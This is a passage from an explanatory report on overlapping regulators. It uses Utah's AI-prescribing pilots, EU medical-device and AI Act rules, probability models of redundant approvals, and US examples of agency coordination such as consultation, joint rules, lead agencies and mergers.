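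Under the original agreement, doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal afterwards, and then only 5 to 10 per cent each month. The state later made the first step stricter by requiring each group of drugs to complete 250 prescriptions before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A good record with allergy tablets therefore no longer counts towards renewing blood thinners without prior approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

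Finding no dangerous errors in 250 renewals is still limited evidence of safety, even if reviewers would have noticed any that occurred. If each renewal carries the same independent risk *p* of a dangerous error, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent, so an error rate of that size would be hard to rule out. Over 10,000 renewals, that rate would mean about 120 dangerous errors.

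After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that disagreements between the system and its doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

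Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The state can reply that the first phase produces those data while a doctor still approves each renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, and it makes the decision to move past that phase the most important one in the pilot.

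### The medical board finds out

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the system went live in January 2026, three months after the agreement. On 20 April, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision and that patients who skip reassessment may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

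Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. Doctronic's system is supposed to ask about such changes, but it can only work with what the patient knows and reports.

The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

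The division holds the legal power, so the board could not veto the pilot. Utah's government had medical advice, but it had bypassed the body that normally advises it on licensing. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals.

### New prescriptions for acne

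On 5 October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne. Choosing a first treatment requires more judgement than renewing one, but the drugs involved carry less risk than many on Doctronic's list. Nolla's system can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, from an approved list. It cannot treat severe acne or accept patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding.

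Review by doctors loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions |
| Doctor approves beforehand | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, in the original agreement | Daily, up to 500 patients |
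| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10 per cent each month | Weekly |
| Medical board's part | Learned of the pilot after launch | Worked with the company before launch |

The AI office's published description of these stages is stricter. Two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the doctors and the AI must agree at least 95 per cent of the time across hundreds of cases before a company can advance. It would be hard to reach hundreds of cases in a stage limited to 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, which would narrowly pass the threshold.

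Every prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence, and that doctor is legally the prescriber. After the first stage, however, the doctor might not see the case until the prescription has reached the pharmacy. A serious adverse event requires a report to the state within 24 hours and a return to full review.

### Who judged the software?

In both pilots the AI office assessed the software with help from outside clinicians, and the licensing division agreed to let it prescribe. Neither body can decide whether the software needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements "but not federal ones". She also asked whether Nolla's system was a device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it.

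Nolla would find it harder to meet the decision-support test, because its system chooses treatments partly from photographs of the patient's face. A photograph that software uses to assess a skin disease is probably a medical image. If so, the system fails the test's first condition, even though a doctor approves every prescription.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the matter was outside its regulatory authority. If the FDA is right, Utah has all the authority it needs, but if the software is a device, the FDA has the power to review it and is unwilling to do so. Utah left the company to decide whether it needs the FDA's permission,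 so it is possible that no public body has settled the question.

The FDA may change its position. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The Chamber, a business lobby, counts systems that can initiate clinical orders among these devices, which would seem to include systems that order prescriptions.

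RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* notes that they also worry about confusion between regulators. NHTSA faces a similar problem as it tries to write a federal driving test for cars. Both agencies regulate products, but judging how well a product does a licensed person's job takes them into an area that states have traditionally regulated.

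Texas and Wyoming are among the states waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services directly. A state licence would settle who authorised the AI to practise, but it would not exempt the software from federal device law. If the FDA later found that a licensed system was an unauthorised device, the federal decision would override the state licence.

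### Payment and consumer protection

A medical product with every necessary permit may still fail if nobody pays for it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covers only what is "reasonable and necessary" for treatment, and private insurers apply their own tests. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, an automated eye examination, in 2018, but Medicare's first national payment rate for that kind of examination did not take effect until 2022. For a product that depends on insured patients, an insurer's agreement to pay therefore works much like another required approval.

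Nolla avoids that obstacle by charging patients directly, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). But Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. A small company that cannot afford to insure itself must find an insurer willing to cover it, so private insurers could block a pilot that the state had approved.

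Health apps outside the FDA's authority must still obey consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make claims they cannot support. In 2015 it brought cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two phone apps that claimed to assess skin cancer risk from a photograph. It can also penalise the companies behind many health apps for sharing users' medical data without permission and failing to notify them, as it did with the drug-discount company GoodRx in 2023. Utah's consumer protection division handles complaints about deceptive business practices in the pilots.

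These laws apply after the fact and depend heavily on what a company has promised. They can punish an app that falsely advertises 99 per cent accuracy, but are much weaker against one that gives bad advice without making such a promise.

### Europe: one device under two laws

In the European Union, national law decides who may practise medicine, while EU law governs medical devices. The clearest overlap is between two EU product laws, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, which both apply to many devices that use AI.

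Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. It examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, and the manufacturer pays for this assessment. Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU.

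Most of the AI Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways for a system to enter that category. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that fall under certain EU safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, but only if the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers systems intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list also includes systems for emergency patient triage.

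An image reader that needs a notified body's certificate is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker does not need a second certificate from a separate AI assessor. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the device assessment, provided that it has the necessary expertise. This avoids concurrent approval, but it gives the same body more to check. Several duties in the two laws are similar:

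| Duty | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Technical documents | Evidence of safety and performance | Details of the AI, in the same file |
| Quality management | Required | Further procedures, which the maker can build into its existing system |
| Monitoring after sale | Required | Further monitoring, which the maker can combine with its existing plan |
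| Reporting serious incidents | Required | For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights law |
| Training data, automatic logs and human oversight | Covered mainly through general safety rules | Specific requirements |

Much of the repetition is in paperwork, which the AI Act lets manufacturers combine. The last row is the main addition. A scanner's software might perform well on average but badly on patients underrepresented in its training data. A good device assessment could find that problem, but the AI Act requires the manufacturer to examine its data for bias.

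In June 2026 the EU postponed these high-risk duties. The deadline for systems in the listed areas of use moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in medical devices and other regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the first of the original deadlines.

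The delay affects those two groups differently. An image reader still needs its certificate under the Medical Device Regulation, so patients lose only the AI Act's extra protection for another year. Software that decides who is eligible for publicly funded health care is on the AI Act's list but is usually not a medical device, so no device assessor checks it, and it will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. Data protection law still applies, but regulators temporarily lack power over hazards that only the AI Act's requirements would cover.

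The European Commission had proposed a more lasting change for medical devices in December 2025. The proposal would move them to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties no longer apply directly, and the Commission could add AI requirements through device law instead. Manufacturers would then have one main set of rules to follow, but patients' protection would depend on which requirements the Commission chose to add.

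## Is overlap waste or a safeguard?

The European Commission's proposal for medical AI would spare manufacturers from complying with two full sets of rules for the same device. Critics of overlap often want something similar because they think a second regulator mostly repeats or contradicts the first. Defenders reply that regulators make mistakes and a second one may catch what the first missed. Both can be right, since an extra check can protect the public while burdening firms.

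### Why legislatures divide authority

Much overlap arises because legislatures pass laws years apart to address the problems of the day, often without adjusting the older ones. In 1981 GAO, Congress's auditing office, identified single-purpose laws as one source of regulatory conflict because they set no priorities among legitimate aims. For example, a clean air law can require one agency to cut pollution while a workplace law requires another to protect workers. A factory that blows workshop fumes outside protects its workers but pollutes the air, and neither law may establish which aim comes first.

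Congress also does much of its work in committees, each with its own field. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces redundant programmes to this system. Committees have their own preferences and procedural rights, so a committee has good reason to place a new programme with an agency it oversees, even if another committee's agency already runs something similar. The House's separate bills for driverless cars and driverless trucks fit this pattern.

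Lawmakers sometimes don't trust one agency to use its power as they want. Farber and O'Connell (2016), in *Agencies as Adversaries*, describe disputes over releasing detainees from Guantánamo Bay. The State Department persuaded other countries to accept detainees, but Congress required the defence secretary to certify that each release met strict security conditions. President Obama usually sided with the State Department, but the certification rule let the Pentagon hold up releases he favoured.

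Divided authority can also be a compromise. Early drafts of the Dodd-Frank Act called for the securities and futures regulators to jointly write many of the rules on swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments. Farber and O'Connell note that the final law gave most of these tasks to one agency or the other and left only some to both.

Better drafting would not remove all overlap. According to the legal site Jotwell's review of their article, Freeman and Rossi see an "irreducible minimum" of overlap because Congress delegates so much authority on such complex subjects.

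### The argument from redundancy

The case for overlap borrows from engineering. Martin Landau, a political scientist, opened a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called the aircraft "a very redundant system". Lofgren (2022), in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, takes up Landau's wider question of whether unreliable units can form a system "with any arbitrarily high reliability".

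The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, gives the example of a car with two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten and neither failure affects the other, both fail one time in a hundred. With a third such circuit, all three would fail one time in a thousand.

For regulators, the argument needs four premises:

1. Any regulator will sometimes approve a dangerous design.
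2. The regulators look for the same dangers, and each can stop the product alone.
3. Their mistakes are independent, so a design that gets past one regulator is no more likely than any other dangerous design to get past the next.
4. Each regulator works as hard as it would if it were the only one.

Suppose two regulators each miss 20 per cent of dangerous designs, and their mistakes are independent. Under concurrent approval, where a design needs both to approve it, only 4 per cent of dangerous designs (0.2 × 0.2) get through. But if each regulator also wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe designs, only 81 per cent of safe designs (0.9 × 0.9) get both approvals, and the other 19 per cent are refused.

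The benefit of overlap shrinks if the regulators tend to make the same mistakes. If each regulator misses a share *m* of dangerous designs and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that passes both is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both regulators always miss the same designs. With a miss rate of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 per cent.

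| Arrangement | Dangerous designs approved (per cent) | Safe designs refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20 | 10 |
| Both must approve, independent mistakes | 4 | 19 |
| Both must approve, correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 14.5 |
| Either may approve, independent mistakes | 36 | 1 |

If a product needs approval from only one of two regulators, a firm refused by one can try the other. Adding the second regulator then makes the public less safe, so overlap protects people only if the second regulator can block a product the first has approved.

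The value of a second veto also depends on how many designs are dangerous. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 are. If the two regulators make mistakes independently, the second stops another 16 dangerous designs and refuses another 81 safe ones, or about five safe designs for every dangerous one. If only 10 in 1,000 are dangerous, it refuses about 56 safe designs for every dangerous one it stops. Many refusals only delay a design, because the applicant can supply better evidence and try again, but delays also cost money and may keep a useful product from people who need it.

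### Shared evidence

Regulators often depend on a machine's maker for test results, incident reports and video. If the maker leaves something out, all the regulators may miss it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, explains that no amount of redundancy can make a system fail less often than its common-cause failures occur.

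A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the maker's data hid the fault in one of every nine dangerous designs, so that every regulator approved them, and each regulator independently missed a tenth of the rest. Each would then miss 20 per cent overall, and 12 per cent would get past both, as in the table. A third regulator using the same data would reduce this only to 11.2 per cent. A single regulator with its own source of data would do better than all three if it missed 10 per cent of all dangerous designs, so in this example better evidence prevents more errors than a second or even a third approval.

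In its first accounts to three regulators, Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but the DMV learned this from another agency. The bus cameras in Austin were similarly useful because Waymo did not control the recordings.

Regulators can also make different mistakes because they have different missions. Farber and O'Connell describe a dispute over the iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted to force Apple to hack the phone. Defence and intelligence officials worried that others could use the same techniques against the United States, and the State Department worried that foreign governments could use them for repression. A second police agency would have been less likely to raise either concern.

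Different missions provide little redundancy if the agencies never examine the same danger, as with driving faults under California's two robotaxi permits.

### Reliance and inaction

An official who knows that another agency will check a design may examine it less carefully, whereas a brake circuit works the same way whether or not the car has a second one.

Ting's (2003) *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* includes this behaviour in a game-theoretic model. A political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences and chooses its policy or how much effort to make. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' preferences differ from its own, but it helps less if even one agency's preferences are similar to the principal's. Several agencies may also achieve less than one, because each has a reason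 to leave the work to the others. Redundancy may be unnecessary if the principal can end an agency's jurisdiction, presumably because the threat gives the agency a reason to comply.

In the earlier example, a single regulator misses 20 per cent of dangerous designs. Two regulators whose mistakes are independent do worse than that only if each slackens enough to miss more than about 45 per cent (0.45 × 0.45 is just over 0.2), which would be a drastic loss of care. But if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is only about 31 per cent, and it is easier to imagine an overstretched agency slipping that far.

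In the regulatory commons that Buzbee describes, potential regulators never take up a problem at all. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture overgraze it because each gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. Buzbee argues that writing on the commons has focused on the users of the resource and neglected the many possible regulators. A regulator that takes on a problem must pay for the research and face the political fight, both of which it can avoid by staying out. Much economic and political writing nevertheless assumes that the usual problem is too much regulation.

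Buzbee's argument applies best to hazards that no one has a duty to address. When several agencies must approve a product before it goes on sale, their inaction mainly delays the firm, but once the product is on sale, inaction leaves the public exposed.

### Workplace chemicals

Todd Aagaard disputes the common view that overlap mainly produces duplicate or conflicting rules. He examined six cases of overlap between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. He found that in all six, the agencies managed their overlap in a way that made regulation more effective.

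Aagaard concludes from these cases that overlapping authority is natural when a problem crosses the boundaries between fields of law, and that it also lets agencies deal with places where statutes do not fit together. For example, a leaking chemical tank can harm the workers beside it and the people living beyond the fence. Workplace law protects the workers, while environmental law covers what escapes. If each agency's authority stopped at the fence, a firm might solve one agency's problem by creating one for the other.

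These six successes show that two agencies can make overlap work, but not how often they do. More recently, firms and unions have been fighting in court and in Congress over the same two agencies' oversight of workplace chemicals. Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* (2026) traces the dispute to a 2016 law that required the EPA to examine how commercial chemicals affect workers' health.

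The EPA has since limited workers' exposure to methylene chloride, a solvent, to 2 parts per million. OSHA's limit is 25. Industry groups have sued, arguing that the EPA should first have let OSHA consider a stricter limit. Randy Rabinowitz, a lawyer for the unions, replies that the limits are consistent, because a firm that meets the EPA's also meets OSHA's. She is right that a firm can obey both, so the rules overlap without conflicting.

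OSHA has trouble updating its limits. David Michaels, who used to run the agency, said it had issued only three limits in 25 years because it must meet heavy requirements to prove that a limit is necessary and feasible. Most of its roughly 500 limits date from the 1960s or earlier. If OSHA were the only regulator, workers would probably have only the older, weaker limit for methylene chloride. The second agency is useful here mainly because OSHA can hardly act, which is also an argument for reforming OSHA's procedures.

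Bob Nocco, who worked with industry groups on the 2016 law, suggests that the EPA write the workplace rules and OSHA enforce them. A draft bill in Congress would instead bar the EPA from issuing a chemical rule inconsistent with another agency's. Nocco thinks this would force the EPA to defer to OSHA's weaker limits.

### What overlap costs firms

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022) provides the best quantitative evidence of cost. It compares the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 with the annual reports of listed companies.

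A computer model sorted the government's text into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, the researchers calculated every agency's share of the words, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1. A topic that one agency handles alone scores 0. If one agency writes 75 per cent of the text and another writes 25 per cent, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375. Aviation safety inspection had about the same score, among the lowest of all topics, while small-business procurement scored about 0.95.

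The researchers then measured how much of each company's annual report dealt with each topic, and used those proportions as weights to average the scores. They compared the resulting measure of each company's exposure to fragmentation in a given year with its results the following year. They controlled for company size, the amount of regulation and how many topics the business covered. In their strictest tests, they also controlled for fixed differences between companies and trends within each industry.

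A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's exposure, a fairly typical difference, had these associations with the next year's results:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs as a share of assets | Up 3.8 per cent of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down 3.2 per cent of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down 4.7 to 5.0 per cent of a standard deviation |
| Newly listed competitors | 0.67 fewer |
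| All listed competitors | 6.1 fewer, where the median company had 26 |

The study's coefficients imply that overheads rise by about one percentage point of assets, or roughly $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets.

To separate duplication from inconsistency, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at topics on which agencies mostly write documents together, since joint documents are less likely to contradict each other. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller for companies that mainly dealt with those topics. The researchers conclude that inconsistency costs firms more than duplication does. The overhead figures only partly support this, because most of the effect remained even where agencies wrote together.

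The results are associations, although the researchers tried to rule out other explanations. For example, leaving out companies whose assets had changed by more than 20 per cent made little difference. The study measures the burden on companies but doesn't count accidents, illnesses or frauds that a second agency may have prevented. It covers only federal agencies, so it provides little evidence about the American split between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of driving.

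Some costs to companies may benefit the public. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) reports that American companies with more fragmented oversight pay higher effective tax rates. One possible reason is that scrutiny by other agencies makes aggressive tax avoidance riskier. The tax authority would consider the extra tax a success, even though companies would count it as a cost of fragmentation.

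In a summary of the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2026) add that small firms become more likely to leave an industry as fragmentation rises. These firms have fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed cost of dealing with several agencies. Promotions in federal employment records are also linked to agency activity, particularly when an agency expands outside its core expertise. Some overlap may therefore come from officials' career incentives rather than a plan to protect the public.

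A study of partnerships between public bodies and private contractors in China also found that bureaucratic redundancy raised the contractors' compliance costs (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*).

### When to add a regulator

In *The More the Merrier*, Biber expects the value of overlap to depend on the policy area, political pressures, the agencies' internal cultures and whether the agencies cooperate or compete. The calculations and cases above allow a more specific answer for safety approvals.

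A second veto is easiest to justify when a mistake could kill many people or cause irreversible damage. In the example with 100 dangerous designs in 1,000, it is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous design does more than about five times as much harm as refusing a safe one, before counting the cost of the review. An aircraft control system could easily meet that threshold, but a delivery robot that moves at walking pace might not, especially if a city can suspend its permit after the first few accidents.

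The second regulator should also have its own evidence and a legal duty to reach its own judgement. Access to raw sensor data, a testing laboratory or reports from the public would make it less likely to repeat the first regulator's mistakes. If the law names the hazards each agency must assess, an agency that skips an assessment cannot easily claim it was relying on the other.

Overlap can protect against capture, which happens when a regulator serves an industry's interests over the public's, but whether it does depends partly on what the interest group wants. When several regulators each hold a veto, a company seeking approval for a dangerous product must win over all of them, while a competitor trying to keep a safe product off the market needs to win over only one. Biber points out that if each agency can act without the other, an interest group has to capture both to stop an activity.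 Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies facing more fragmented regulation spend less on lobbying, perhaps because it is harder to know which agency to lobby.

A single regulator will usually do better when decisions are closely connected. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine agencies with competing missions. In the model, combining the missions makes an agency's priorities less clear, but can still be better than separating them if the tasks need coordination. For example, changing a drone's route can reduce noise over houses but bring the drone closer to a helicopter, so one body needs to weigh both effects.

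One regulator is also preferable if a second would run the same test on the same company data, as when two agencies inspect the same windscreen wipers. The money for the second regulator would do more good if it paid for independent testing by the first. This works best where the legislature can hold the first regulator to account by changing its leadership or taking away its jurisdiction if it neglects the task. A legislature without that control has a stronger reason to fund a second regulator.

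## Ways of joining regulators up, and their record

A legislature that keeps several regulators needs a way to coordinate their decisions. The tools range from requiring one agency to ask another's opinion to merging the agencies, and they suit different problems. For example, two agencies can agree on which will act first, but an agreement cannot give either one a power that the legislature withheld.

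### A duty to consult

The weakest consultation laws only permit agencies to talk. American pesticide law says that the EPA "may consult" other agencies before it registers a product, which it could probably have done anyway. Freeman and Rossi arrange the stronger versions by how much they demand of the agency making the decision:

- Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency planning a major project must consult the wildlife agencies about protected species.
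- The EPA must ask the agriculture and health secretaries about its pesticide rules. If they reply in writing within 30 days, it must publish their comments and its response.
- The federal energy regulator, FERC, must seek other agencies' recommendations before it licenses a hydropower dam. It can reject one only if it publishes findings that the recommendation conflicts with the law.
- The interior secretary cannot issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees, which amounts to concurrent approval.

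Consultation mainly fills gaps in information, and it can reveal a conflict early enough to avoid it. It has had its most striking results under the Endangered Species Act. The agency planning a project formally keeps the decision, but it risks penalties and defeat in court if it ignores the wildlife agencies. The Supreme Court said in 1997 that their opinion has "a powerful coercive effect".

Consultation takes staff time and causes delay. Freeman and Rossi add that comments often arrive after the first agency has largely finished its analysis, and that officials may treat consultation as a formality. The law also needs to specify what happens if the agencies disagree, as the Pentagon and the FAA did over the laser at El Paso.

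### Written agreements

Agencies often sign a memorandum of understanding, a short document that divides tasks or sets procedures. It is quick to write and easy to change, and it works well where the agencies' authority overlaps. In 1954 the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that only one of them would bring a case against a given party over prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise. A memorandum can also give an agency access to information it lacks. Under one from 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can request trading data from the futures regulator.

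But these agreements are generally not binding. Courts rarely enforce them, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating. Freeman and Rossi found outdated agreements still formally in place in food safety and border security. No central database collects them, so outsiders may not know one exists.

An agreement between agencies can achieve little, as the approval of long-distance power lines shows. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays on federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The department and eight other agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still dealt with one agency after another, and the delays persisted.

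### Joint rules

In a joint rulemaking, two or more agencies adopt a shared text, usually after public comment. This is the most direct way to resolve a conflict between agencies that already have the power to act.

In 2009, American carmakers faced three sets of standards. NHTSA regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, and the EPA was preparing limits on greenhouse gases in grams per mile. California had its own greenhouse gas limits, which thirteen other states had adopted. Under the federal statutes, NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay fines instead of complying, but the EPA could not.

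At President Obama's urging, the two agencies wrote their standards together. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and agreed on common tests and reports. The target in the final 2010 rule was a fleet average of about 35.5 miles per gallon, or 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, by 2016. Small-volume manufacturers that had relied on paying fines got a temporary alternative standard. California agreed to accept compliance with the federal rule, so carmakers could satisfy all three regulators with one fleet.

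Joint rulemaking took much staff time and depended on continued political support. The agencies returned to separate rulemakings in 2021. Still, the method would suit the driverless truck stopped on a highway, because the truck's warning lights concern both NHTSA and the federal truck regulator.

### How often agencies coordinate without an order

Joint rules are a small share of federal rulemaking. Freeman and Rossi report figures from the National Archives:

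| Year | Joint rules | All rules | Joint share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 98 | 3,578 | 2.7 |
| 2009 | 137 | 3,453 | 4.0 |
| 2010 | 139 | 3,572 | 3.9 |

From 1997 to 2016, groups of agencies produced almost 3,000 rules, or about 150 a year. That is not many, given that the average federal law gives authority to almost three agencies. Agencies started most of this joint policymaking without an order from Congress or the president.

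Agencies may cooperate voluntarily for political reasons. A joint rule takes more effort than a separate one, so it can persuade a sceptical president that the policy is worth having. It also spreads any punishment among several agencies. Data on joint rulemaking fit this explanation. Agencies are more likely to cooperate when they expect opposition from above and when they can reach agreement easily, which similar political leanings help them do. In 2020, for instance, the federal public health and emergency agencies jointly recommended a slower reopening of the economy than President Trump wanted, and his eventual plan moved towards theirs.

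If this explanation is right, agencies with very different aims are the least likely to cooperate on their own, although they may need to most. Counts of joint rules also leave out informal contact. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several departments who met regularly over lunch for twenty-five years to share information and work on common problems.

### A lead agency

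A lead agency organises the work of the others. The power line agencies tried this twice. In 2006 they put the Department of Energy in charge, with little effect. In 2009 nine agencies signed a new agreement. It made the departments of the Interior and Agriculture the leads for projects on federal land, because they manage most of it, and FERC the lead for other applications. The agreement also set deadlines, and the agencies agreed to review each project together and keep a single record.

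Freeman and Rossi credit the second agreement with cutting duplication, but they wrote only about two years after it and describe its design without measuring whether approvals became faster. The first agreement also named a leader, so naming one is not enough.

A lead agency can shorten a series of overlapping reviews, but it may favour its own mission. It can end a conflict only if it has the authority to overrule the other agencies. Freeman and Rossi think that serious disputes need an arbiter above the agencies, such as the council that Congress created for financial regulators. The White House acted as arbiter in El Paso. Federal and state regulators have no such arbiter, apart from the courts on questions of law.

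### Shared testing

A sandbox or pilot scheme mainly supplies information, and it binds only the regulators that take part. Utah's pilots gave the state evidence on AI prescribing, but they could not settle whether the software was a medical device because the FDA did not take part.

Britain opened applications for a self-driving pilot scheme on 22 May 2026. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the passenger service, and the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the vehicle. The DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* explains that the two assessments can run in parallel. The DVSA also seeks the necessary local consents and consults the emergency services. Firms may therefore avoid some of the wait that Waymo had in California, where one review followed the other.

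Regulators running a pilot spend time on a handful of firms, and the public bears some of the risk. A good result in one city may also be weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere.

### An independent accident investigator

An investigator that had no part in approving a machine has no earlier decision to defend. Its findings help fill gaps in information, but like the National Transportation Safety Board, it usually cannot order anyone to act on them.

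In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had not designed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it criticised Arizona's oversight of the testing. In November 2019 it recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments, which until then had been voluntary. The investigation gave NHTSA the information it had lacked, but NHTSA remained unwilling to act on it and still does not require the assessments.

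### Preemption

Preemption ends a conflict between levels of government without requiring them to cooperate, though courts may take years to decide how far it reaches.

Preempting a conflicting state or local rule can also leave a gap in regulation. When a federal court struck down Newton's limits on drone flights, no federal privacy rule replaced them, because the FAA had declined to write one. Congress could reduce this risk for driverless cars by preempting state law only once a federal driving standard is in force, but the SELF DRIVE Act would preempt it sooner.

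### Merger

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined functions from more than forty agencies in a new Department of Homeland Security. Congress tried to define the responsibilities of the agencies that enforce drug and immigration laws, but the agencies continued to dispute them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office warned that the arrangements for drug investigations could lead to duplicated work and endanger officers.

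Freeman and Rossi conclude that a merger often turns a problem between agencies into a problem inside one. The merged body also has to work with the agencies left outside it. For example, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies, but the director still has to coordinate with the Pentagon's intelligence units. Mergers are also politically difficult, because congressional committees may lose the agencies they oversee. In the 2010 financial reforms, Congress left the securities and futures regulators separate despite proposals to combine them.

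A merger gives rival agencies a common superior, who can settle their disputes if willing to use that authority. NHTSA and the truck regulator both answer to the transportation secretary but still have separate rules and statutes.

Camacho and Glicksman (2021) explain in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* why mergers can disappoint. Lawmakers choose separately how far to centralise authority, how much of it should overlap, and how closely agencies should coordinate. A merger centralises authority but may leave the overlap and poor coordination untouched. Lawmakers can also choose differently for each task, for instance by putting all crash reports in a national database while the states continue to issue permits. Biber (2012) expects the choice between combining decisions and splitting them to recur however many agencies there are.

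### Freeman and Rossi's evaluation

Freeman and Rossi judge the milder tools by their efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. They accept that coordination takes agencies time at first, but expect it to save money later by preventing inconsistent rules. They also think coordination makes it harder for a company to play one regulator off against another.

They recommend joint rules for requirements that bind companies, because such rules are public, can be challenged in court and are hard to reverse. Consultation suits an agency that tends to overlook other points of view. Written agreements are better for internal matters, such as sharing staff or data, partly because the public may never see them.

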